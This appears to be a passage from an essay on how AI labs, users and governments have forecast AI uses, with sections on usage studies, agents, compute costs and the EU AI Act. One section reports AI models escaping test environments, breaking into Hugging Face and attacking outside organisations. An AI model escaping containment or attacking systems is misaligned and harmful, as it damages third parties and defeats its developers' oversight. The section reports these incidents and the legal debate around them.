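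OpenAI misjudged people's attachment again on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that they had lost a companion or a familiar collaborator. Within about a day, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of the old model's qualities mattered to people, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. OpenAI had expected people to switch gladly to a more capable model, and most did switch. When it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure is somewhat misleading, because people with free accounts could no longer choose it. Even so, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users was probably several hundred thousand people.

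### What people use chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is the largest published study of the service. It covers about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the messages into categories, so that no researcher had to read them. The study left out business accounts, people under 18 and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their conversations. The approximate shares of the main topics were:

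| | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas) | 29% | 29% |
| Writing and editing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |

Messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 percent of all ChatGPT messages between June 2024 and June 2025. Work messages also grew quickly, from about 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had tried to estimate the effect of language models by going through lists of job tasks. That was a reasonable way to study jobs, but it would have missed most of what people now do with ChatGPT.

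Only 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. A popular article by Marc Zao-Sanders had ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of such models in 2025, but it relied on posts in online forums. People may be more likely to post about an AI therapist than about using AI to correct an email. Anthropic's study found a similarly small share, with 2.9 percent of 4.5 million conversations with its Claude models involving emotional support, personal advice or companionship.

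A small share of ChatGPT's messages or users can still be a large number. Users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so 1.9 percent is roughly 340 million a week. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Anthropic regularly publishes its own study, the Anthropic Economic Index. For the March 2026 report, it sampled a million conversations from its Claude website and app in February, and a million exchanges through its API. Claude matched each one to a task in O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in their jobs. The ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of conversations on the website and app, down from 24 percent in November. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent over the same months, while coursework fell from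 19 to 12 percent. About a third of conversations involved computing or mathematics, whereas programming made up only about 4 percent of messages in the ChatGPT study.

The difference is so large that neither company's users can be assumed to be typical. Programmers had also begun to use separate coding tools, which the ChatGPT study didn't cover, so the falling share of technical help doesn't mean they were losing interest in AI.

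### What sorting conversations can show

These studies measure what people ask for much better than surveys do, because they don't depend on memory. But their categories limit what they can find. O*NET contains only tasks that people already do for pay, so a father's request for help with his daughter's fractions is classified as a teacher's task, and a new kind of use has to be classified under the closest existing task.

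Small categories are also hard to measure. Suppose that 2 percent of messages are about personal problems, and that the sorting model recognises 80 percent of them but wrongly adds 1 percent of all other messages:

- Correctly labelled: 0.80 × 2% = 1.6% of all messages
- Wrongly labelled: 0.01 × 98% = 0.98%
- Measured share: 2.58%, of which 38 percent is wrong

The total is fairly accurate, but more than a third of the messages in the category don't belong there. Chatterji and colleagues compared their model's labels with people's labels on a small set of public conversations. The labels agreed well on whether a message was about work but only moderately on its topic, so some personal advice may have been labeled as practical guidance.

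Chat logs also cover only the conversation, so they can't show whether a student learned anything, whether a patient followed the advice, or what someone would have done without the chatbot. A use's share of messages is also a poor guide to its importance, as with email on the ARPANET.

### Personal agents in autumn 2026

AI agents can act for people, for example by browsing the web, sending email or buying things. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI suggested using its agent to prepare for client meetings, make a slide deck, or plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients.

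OpenAI found another use by watching customers. Android Authority reports that OpenAI made a coding agent, also called Codex, for developers, but people started using it for other kinds of work. In July 2026 OpenAI built Codex into a general office agent, ChatGPT Work. Codex had just over 2 million weekly users earlier in the year, and by late September the two products together had more than 35 million, according to Sina's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026).

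Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had greater ambitions. In July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, forecast that billions of people would rely on personal AI agents (PYMNTS, *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents*, 2026). Meta launched its agent, Muse, on September 8, and its announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes the agent as helping people meet their goals. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the uses Meta intended: schedules, shopping, email, travel, and long-term projects such as a year of exercise or a new business.

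Six weeks later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and a quarter of them used it daily. Zuckerberg told investors that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, quotes him as saying that volumes were "above what any of us expected" and that Meta therefore had to ask its payment company to raise credit limits. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, adds that many people connected Muse to their email or calendars.

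Meta had therefore named the leading use but underestimated how much people would spend. Zuckerberg didn't disclose what Meta had expected, so nobody can calculate a forecast ratio. He had a reason to emphasise shopping, since Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps make.

The forecast of billions is much harder to judge. Meta is building capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years, about 100 times as many as had set up Muse by October. Early sign-ups are a poor guide to later use. Threads, Meta's text-based social network, gained 100 million sign-ups in five days in 2023, lost most of its daily users within weeks, and later recovered.

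OpenAI's expectations for its personal agents, called Dots, were vaguer. On September 29, *Introducing dots* described them as "built to handle everything", which can't fail as a forecast of use because it rules nothing out. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* mentions meetings, travel, debugging and other workplace tasks. The analyst Benedict Evans complained that the launch video mixed software engineering with wedding planning, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the journalist Casey Newton. Newton estimated that his Dot did about two hours of work and took 15 minutes of his time, but METR's trial showed that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

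At first, personal accounts could use Dots only with a subscription that cost at least $100 a month. Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used them. After testing Dots on some cheaper accounts in November, OpenAI opened them to all Plus subscribers on December 2. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* put household tasks first, such as noticing a higher internet bill, claiming a refund when a television's price drops, or looking for a flat. The change in emphasis could reflect what early users did, or just the tastes of people who pay $20 a month. OpenAI has not published figures on what people do with Dots.

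### Can early release replace forecasting?

Altman's answer to Ortiz summarizes OpenAI's general policy. The company argued in 2022 that releasing models had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. It analyses the risks first, starts with a small number of users, watches what they do, and changes its rules as it learns. If nobody can forecast uses well, discovering them quickly may work better for a company than trying to predict them.

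History supports this argument. IBM did well with the PC partly because it left room for others to invent uses for it, and the people who built the ARPANET made much better forecasts about email after they had used it. Codex is a recent example, since a company that insisted on predicting every use of a programming agent might never have found out that office workers wanted one.

The method works best when a harm is common, quick and visible to the company. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But the small test before that release gave a misleading result because the people in it liked the flattery. At least for a while, user ratings and repeat use can't reveal a harm that users enjoy.

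Small trials also miss rare harms. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 people has about a 90 percent chance of finding no cases (0.99999^10,000). If 1.2 billion people used the product, 12,000 would be seriously harmed. A larger trial helps only if the company knows what to look for.

Slow harms can take longer to appear than companies wait before expanding a product's release. OpenAI learned how attached people were to GPT-4o when it removed the model, fifteen months after releasing it. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Raine, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death, but it acknowledged that August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Short tests would not reveal this problem. OpenAI made Dots available to all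 Plus subscribers about nine weeks after their first launch. It credited improved efficiency for the expansion, while *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents it as part of a contest with Meta. Neither reason concerns whether OpenAI had finished learning how people used Dots.

Some harms fall on people who never use the product, such as the targets of a fraud, and they can't rate its answers. A company can watch and correct only the models that run on its own machines. Once it publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, it can't see most uses or take the model back. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone in a few days, but it couldn't do that with GPT-2 because it had published the weights.

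## Do AI labs now have the same reasons to misjudge as past incumbents?

Since GPT-2, OpenAI has kept its strongest models in data centres and charged people to use them over the internet. Anthropic and Google do the same. In a talk in June 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, compared this arrangement with the time-sharing of the 1960s. He argued that language models are so expensive to run that it makes sense to keep them in one place for many people to share, and that the personal-computer revolution for these models had not happened yet.

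If the comparison holds, the labs are in roughly the same position as General Electric in 1968. They rent out machines that few customers could afford to own, and they could lose the rental revenue if customers found something cheaper to run themselves.

### Why people share a model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model fills 70 gigabytes and the chip reads 3,500 gigabytes a second, it can read the whole model 50 times a second, which gives one person about 50 tokens a second. If the chip handles 40 people's requests together, each read produces a token for every person. The total rises to almost 2,000 tokens a second, and the chip costs about the same to run.

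MIT's CTSS, an early time-sharing system, saved money by serving other people while one user paused to think. Sharing a language model saves money this way too, but it also does so when everyone is busy, because someone who ran the model alone would pay for the whole chip and use at most a fortieth of its output.

Cheaper chips alone would not remove this advantage, so it may last longer than Grosch's law did. But once a private machine is cheap enough, few people will care that sharing is cheaper, as happened with the computer utility.

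### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified the day a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

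The lag is longer in some fields. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity scored where closed models had stood six to seven months before. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates for other abilities:

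| What the test measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |

The estimates come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is growing. They also compare only models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

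Even with a short lag, most customers can't run the large open-weight models at home. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Most people who want such a model will still rent it from a company with a data centre. In this respect the models are more like the services that two small firms built on IBM's CP-67 than like the Apple II. Any hosting company can offer the same model, which threatens the labs' prices but not the business of renting out models.

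Small models that run on a consumer's own graphics card are a closer parallel to the personal computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that they performed as well as the best models had a year or less earlier.

How much this threatens the labs depends on whether customers need the best model. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model in September was three points behind the closed leader on one index and cost 60 percent as much. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has reason to emphasise such comparisons. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make existing tasks cheaper. If so, a lab can charge a high price for each new ability for only a few months, and its revenue depends on developing the next one before open models catch up.

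Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will gain ground in repetitive automated work, while closed labs could pull ahead in another area by training directly on users' feedback. A lab is also most likely to misjudge how people use AI for repetitive work, because it would see its own sales slow but not what people were doing with other companies' models.

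### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google had a chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its researchers described one, Meena, in a paper in January 2020, and the company demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, at its developer conference in May 2021. Google did not open its chatbot Bard to the public until March 21, 2023, 22 months after the demonstration and less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

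Google's search business is the closest modern test of the replacement effect. In 2022, Google earned about $162 billion from advertising on search and related products, more than half the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements, which was a risk for Google but not for OpenAI, which had no search business. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

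Google also moved quickly once a rival had acted, as the theory predicts, because waiting could no longer protect its old profits.

But statements by Google's leaders suggest that it held back its chatbot more to protect its reputation. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, told employees that a chatbot that made things up would put Google's reputation at greater risk than a small company's. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2023 that Google's executives had earlier refused to release the chatbot because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of the chatbot's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had left Google in 2021 and started their own chatbot company.

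Chatbot errors were a real danger to Google's reputation. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google had the same conflict over a shared asset, in this case its reputation, that IBM had with the PCjr. Google announced Bard after ChatGPT had shown that the public would put up with a chatbot's errors, which also fits this explanation.

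The evidence for the replacement effect is therefore circumstantial. The effect may still have mattered, since executives were unlikely to tell their staff that they were holding back a product to protect advertising. If they feared losing search revenue, the fear was premature, because that revenue rose to about $198 billion in 2024.

There is less evidence that Google misjudged what people would do with a chatbot. When Google demonstrated its language model LaMDA, it said it wanted to build better conversation into its search engine, voice assistant and office software. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said at Stanford University in December 2025 that the company had invested too little in language models and had been afraid to release a chatbot that said foolish things. He was describing both an underestimate and a failure to act, but he was speaking three years after ChatGPT had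 made the mistake obvious.

### Buying computing capacity a year too early or too late

Data centres take a year or more to build, so labs must order capacity for demand they haven't seen. In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected yearly revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. He thought a shortage of computing power was both more likely and more harmful to OpenAI than a surplus.

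Dario Amodei was more worried about buying too much computing capacity. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, he said that if Anthropic bought enough for its revenue to keep growing tenfold a year, and the growth came one year late, it would go bankrupt.

A simple example shows how both men could be right. Suppose that a lab expects to sell $100 billion of AI services next year. The capacity for this costs $60 billion, which the lab must commit now, and it has no other costs. Demand then arrives on time, a year late or a year early. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times, so the table uses threefold and tenfold growth:

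| | Threefold growth | Tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Demand on time: profit | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Demand a year late: sales | $33 billion | $10 billion |
| Demand a year late: profit | −$27 billion | −$50 billion |
| Demand a year early: profit | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Demand a year early: sales turned away | $200 billion | $900 billion |

If demand comes early, the lab still makes its $40 billion, but customers it turns away may go to a competitor and stay there. If demand comes late, the lab with tenfold growth loses five times its yearly sales. A lab avoids a loss only if the late year's sales cover the $60 billion, which means its sales must normally grow less than 1.67-fold a year (100 ÷ 60). Both companies have grown much faster than that. Delays are more dangerous for faster-growing labs, which may be why Amodei sounded more cautious than Altman.

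The example is harsher than reality in some ways. A lab can rent out spare capacity, postpone some orders or raise money to survive a bad year. Annual demand is also unlikely to reach a trillion dollars early. But the example shows that a lab could forecast exactly what people will use AI for and still fail because people started using it that way a year later than the lab expected.

A large order is weak evidence of what a lab expects, because leaders who think a shortage is worse than a surplus will sensibly order more than they expect to need. Mark Zuckerberg reasoned this way in September 2025, when he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that Meta ran a greater risk by being too slow.

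### What people at Anthropic expect

IBM and AT&T are remembered mainly for expecting too little, but people who work at AI labs expect more of AI than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and American adults many of the same questions. Among the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

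*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports a survey of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, and its median result for American economic growth in 2030 was 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for the staff. Both rates are far above the 2 to 3 percent that Americans are used to. The economy would double in about thirteen years at the public's rate and in less than four and a half at the staff's.

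People who expect AI to change everything are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and many of its employees stand to gain if investors agree with them. Both are reasons to suspect that the staff expect too much of AI. But they also use it more intensively than most people. Sacher and colleagues found that 59 percent of the staff said a task suited to AI took a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26 percent of Americans who use AI at work. Many staff write software, which AI does unusually well, so they could be right about their own jobs and wrong about everyone else's. They may also misjudge the time AI saves them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

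The forecast of a Nobel-level discovery concerns only what AI will be able to do. The growth figures also depend on how quickly millions of organisations change the way they work, and Anthropic's staff have no special knowledge of that.

### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's own research?

AI labs also use their own models, and in Anthropic's case an outside group has been able to check what the lab said. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that the company's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the earlier pace, though it would not have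 been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

The published evidence leaves plenty of room for doubt. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The evaluators had stronger evidence, but readers can't see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers.

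METR also thought that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its public risk report in August. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. In a private version, its central estimate was just below twofold. The company suspected that this estimate was too high rather than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

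The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

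METR (2026) had earlier objected, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, based on other evidence.

Anthropic may have chosen the lower wording in August out of caution about an uncertain number, and no public evidence shows that it did so to stay below its own threshold. Still, the episode resembles one account of IBM's PC forecast, in which managers wrote down a smaller figure than they believed because of how headquarters would react. A lab's published estimate can be lower than its private one even when large predictions help it attract investors.

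Employees gave much higher estimates than METR did. In informal polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but both figures could be roughly right. Suppose half the time needed to develop a model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs that AI doesn't speed up. Development then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 = 0.54 of the old time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast.

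Outsiders had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Insiders' high expectations were closer to the truth in this case, but the case concerns research at a lab, where AI works best and users know it best.

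### Do the labs' incentives reverse the error?

AT&T could refuse packet switching without losing customers, because most Americans had no other telephone company. Each AI lab has several strong competitors. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Most of that year came before the essay, so the finding doesn't show that Amodei ignored his own advice. But a lab that slows down alone can expect others to overtake it, so it has little reason to dismiss a promising new use.

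Labs also have much better records of what customers do than past incumbents had. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. DEC would have had to visit its customers to collect similar information. But a lab's records cover only people who use its own products. Seagate also knew its desktop customers well when it underestimated the demand for drives in portable computers.

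These differences probably change the direction of the error, but only for some questions. Labs have an incentive to overestimate total demand for AI, because high forecasts attract investors and a shortage of capacity looks worse to them than a surplus. But they have an incentive to underestimate how much work will move to cheap models that others run. The promoters of the computer utility similarly overestimated how much work would stay on central machines.

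So far the labs have not consistently expected too much, as OpenAI's opposite errors about ChatGPT and its plugins show.

### What would show that a lab is misjudging uses now?

The best evidence that a lab had repeated Seagate's mistake would be a plan, written beforehand, showing the share of sales the lab expected from each kind of work. If the lab expected little demand for some kind of work because its current customers weren't asking for it, and that work then grew quickly on other companies' models, the lab would have made the same mistake. Falling revenue would not be enough evidence, since a lab can also lose customers because its product is worse or its prices are too high.

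Idle data centres would be easier for outsiders to notice. Suppose a lab can't sell half of its new capacity a year after opening it, even at a price that only covers running costs. If total AI use has also fallen short of the lab's forecast, the lab misjudged demand or its timing. If total use has grown as the lab predicted, but much of it runs on open-weight models in other companies' data centres or on people's own machines, the lab predicted demand correctly but misjudged where people would get their AI.

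## Have governments misjudged how AI would be deployed?

Governments have less data than AI labs on what people do with AI, but they still have to write laws, plan power supplies, project employment and invest public money based on how they expect AI to be used. They did the same with earlier computers, so some of their expectations are old enough to check.

### A law based on intended purpose

On April 21, 2021, the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed the AI Act, which would ban a few uses of AI and impose strict requirements on "high-risk" systems. According to the proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum*, a system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, as in existing product safety law. A program that sorts job applications would be high-risk because its maker sells it for recruitment, while a program that sorts holiday photographs would not.

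Regulating a product by its intended use works when it has only one, but not for a language model. The same model can sort job applications, write poems and explain a medical report, and its developer may not intend any of these in particular. If the requirements depend only on the developer's intention, they don't apply to the model itself, but to the firm that adapts it for recruitment, which can't inspect the training data or repair the model. If they cover every possible use, the developer has to meet the requirements for all of them, including uses no customer will ever try.

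The Commission had some warning, since OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to developers ten months earlier. It foresaw part of what happened, because it proposed that people should know when they are talking to a machine. To allow for surprises, it gave itself the power to add high-risk uses later, but only within areas already on its list. It wrongly expected companies to sell a separate AI product for each purpose, much as they sell toys and medical devices.

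The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate, at first made the problem worse. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text from that November, treats general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so selling or using one triggers none of the Act's requirements. France took over the negotiations in January 2022 and reversed this. Its draft of that May, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), contains new articles for general-purpose systems. The governments adopted their common position on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials had therefore noticed the gap before ChatGPT made it obvious, though they had left the Commission to work out the details later.

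The final Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models. These are models that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", according to the legal definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*. Developers must document these models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce its dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

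Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

That is about 3 percent of the threshold. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text would be well above it. Regulators can apply this test without predicting what anybody will do with a model. But the test does depend on a forecast about capability, namely that dangerous abilities will continue to need this much computing. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing, so the Act lets the Commission change the threshold.

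### Agents that escaped from tests

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission first used these powers that month to ask leading developers about security, safety and copyright.

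The hardest case so far involves models that no customer was using. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but that its AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January.

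Lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission won't police the tests, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

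The Act's wording offers some support to both sides. The text of Article 2 published by Mishcon de Reya excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and an agent inside another company's computers is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended to test a model by attacking Hugging Face. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, has set out another argument for applying the Act, which is that a system can fall under it once its developer deploys it internally. This would help the Commission only if the agents were doing the company's work at the time, rather than being tested.

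The lawyers seem to have the better case on the wording alone. The Commission has a better argument from the exemption's purpose. The exemption is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to the recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and neither aim requires protecting a break-in.

The disputed research exemption reflects a wrong forecast of capability. When the Council first added a research exemption to the draft in November 2021, a model under test could do very little to outsiders, so it was reasonable to assume that harm would begin when somebody sold or used it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, still said on October 9, 2026, that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). A court may have to decide whether she is right.

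### Half the power grid

Electricity forecasts are easier to check because they contain numbers. In May 1999 the consultants Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8 percent of America's electricity and that computing of all kinds used 13 percent. They expected the digital economy to use half of the supply within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article, which estimates that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data takes about a pound of coal. At that rate, a seven-gigabyte film would need 3,500 pounds, or about 1.6 tonnes.

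The government did not make this forecast, and the head of the federal agency for energy statistics told a congressional subcommittee in February 2000 that Mills's figures were much too high. Jonathan Koomey, of the government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had reached the same conclusion by checking the assumptions one at a time. Mills had assumed, for example, that a personal computer and its monitor drew 1,000 watts, but measurements gave 150 to 200. With better figures, the internet's share of electricity use fell by a factor of about eight. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, Koomey (2000) estimated that all office, telephone and network equipment used about 3 percent of the country's electricity, not 13. He also pointed out that electricity sales had grown more slowly since 1995, when internet use began to rise sharply, than in the ten years before.

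Mills overestimated how much electricity computers already used, so his forecast would have been far too high even if he had predicted the growth correctly. His sponsor, which was linked to the coal industry, wanted to show that limits on coal would harm the economy. Koomey's work had funding from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which might have preferred the opposite answer, but anyone could use a meter to check his figure for a computer's electricity use.

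Official forecasts since then have been wrong in both directions. In 2007 the EPA predicted that American data centres would double their electricity use in five years. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Recession's silver lining* (2011) reports that their use grew by only 36 percent between 2005 and 2010, and Berkeley Lab later lowered that figure to 24 percent. The recession reduced purchases of servers. Companies had also begun to run several virtual machines on each computer, an idea IBM's Cambridge group had developed in the 1960s.

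Berkeley Lab then made the opposite mistake. In 2016 it forecast that consumption would rise only from 70 terawatt-hours in 2014 to 73 in 2020, as Koomey's *Surprise!* summarises. It later estimated consumption at 76 terawatt-hours for 2018 and 176 for 2023. The forecasters had extended a flat trend and had not allowed for a large new use, which turned out to be AI.

Even current electricity use is uncertain. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimated that American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. They lowered the laboratory's figures for earlier years, mainly because newer data showed that fewer AI chips had been shipped than previously thought. They expect data centres to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843.

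The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected in November 2026 that data centres worldwide would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. That is growth of 15.6 percent a year, whereas the forecast by Smith and colleagues implies 22.5 percent a year for the United States. If both are right, the American share of the world total will rise from about 46 percent in 2024 to about 65 percent in 2030.

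The two forecasts treat shortages differently, which may explain part of the gap. Smith and colleagues start from the chips manufacturers expect to ship and do not model changes in grid power availability. The IEA expects slow grid connections and scarce equipment to limit growth. If the IEA is right about the grid, an American forecast based on chip shipments will probably be wrong about timing, because some chips will have to wait for electricity.

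### Automation and jobs

In 1964, when many Americans feared that automation would cause mass unemployment, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, was calmer than the public debate. The commission found that output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 3.2 percent a year since 1947, up from 2 percent in the decades before. It considered this a real acceleration but not a revolution, and blamed the high unemployment of the previous years mainly on weak demand.

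Its reasoning depends on a simple relation:

growth in hours worked ≈ growth in output − growth in output per hour

If output per hour rises by 3 percent a year and the labour force by 1.5 percent, and people's hours stay the same, output must grow by about 4.5 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. The commission believed the government could achieve enough growth through its taxes and spending, so that machines would eliminate particular jobs without reducing the total amount of work.

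The commission was right for the next few years. Unemployment fell from about 5 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969, partly because of spending on the Vietnam War. Over the longer term, the commission was right that automation would not cause mass unemployment, but it did not foresee how slowly productivity would grow after 1973. It had also recommended a minimum income and public jobs for people who couldn't find other work, which would have protected workers even if its forecast had been wrong.

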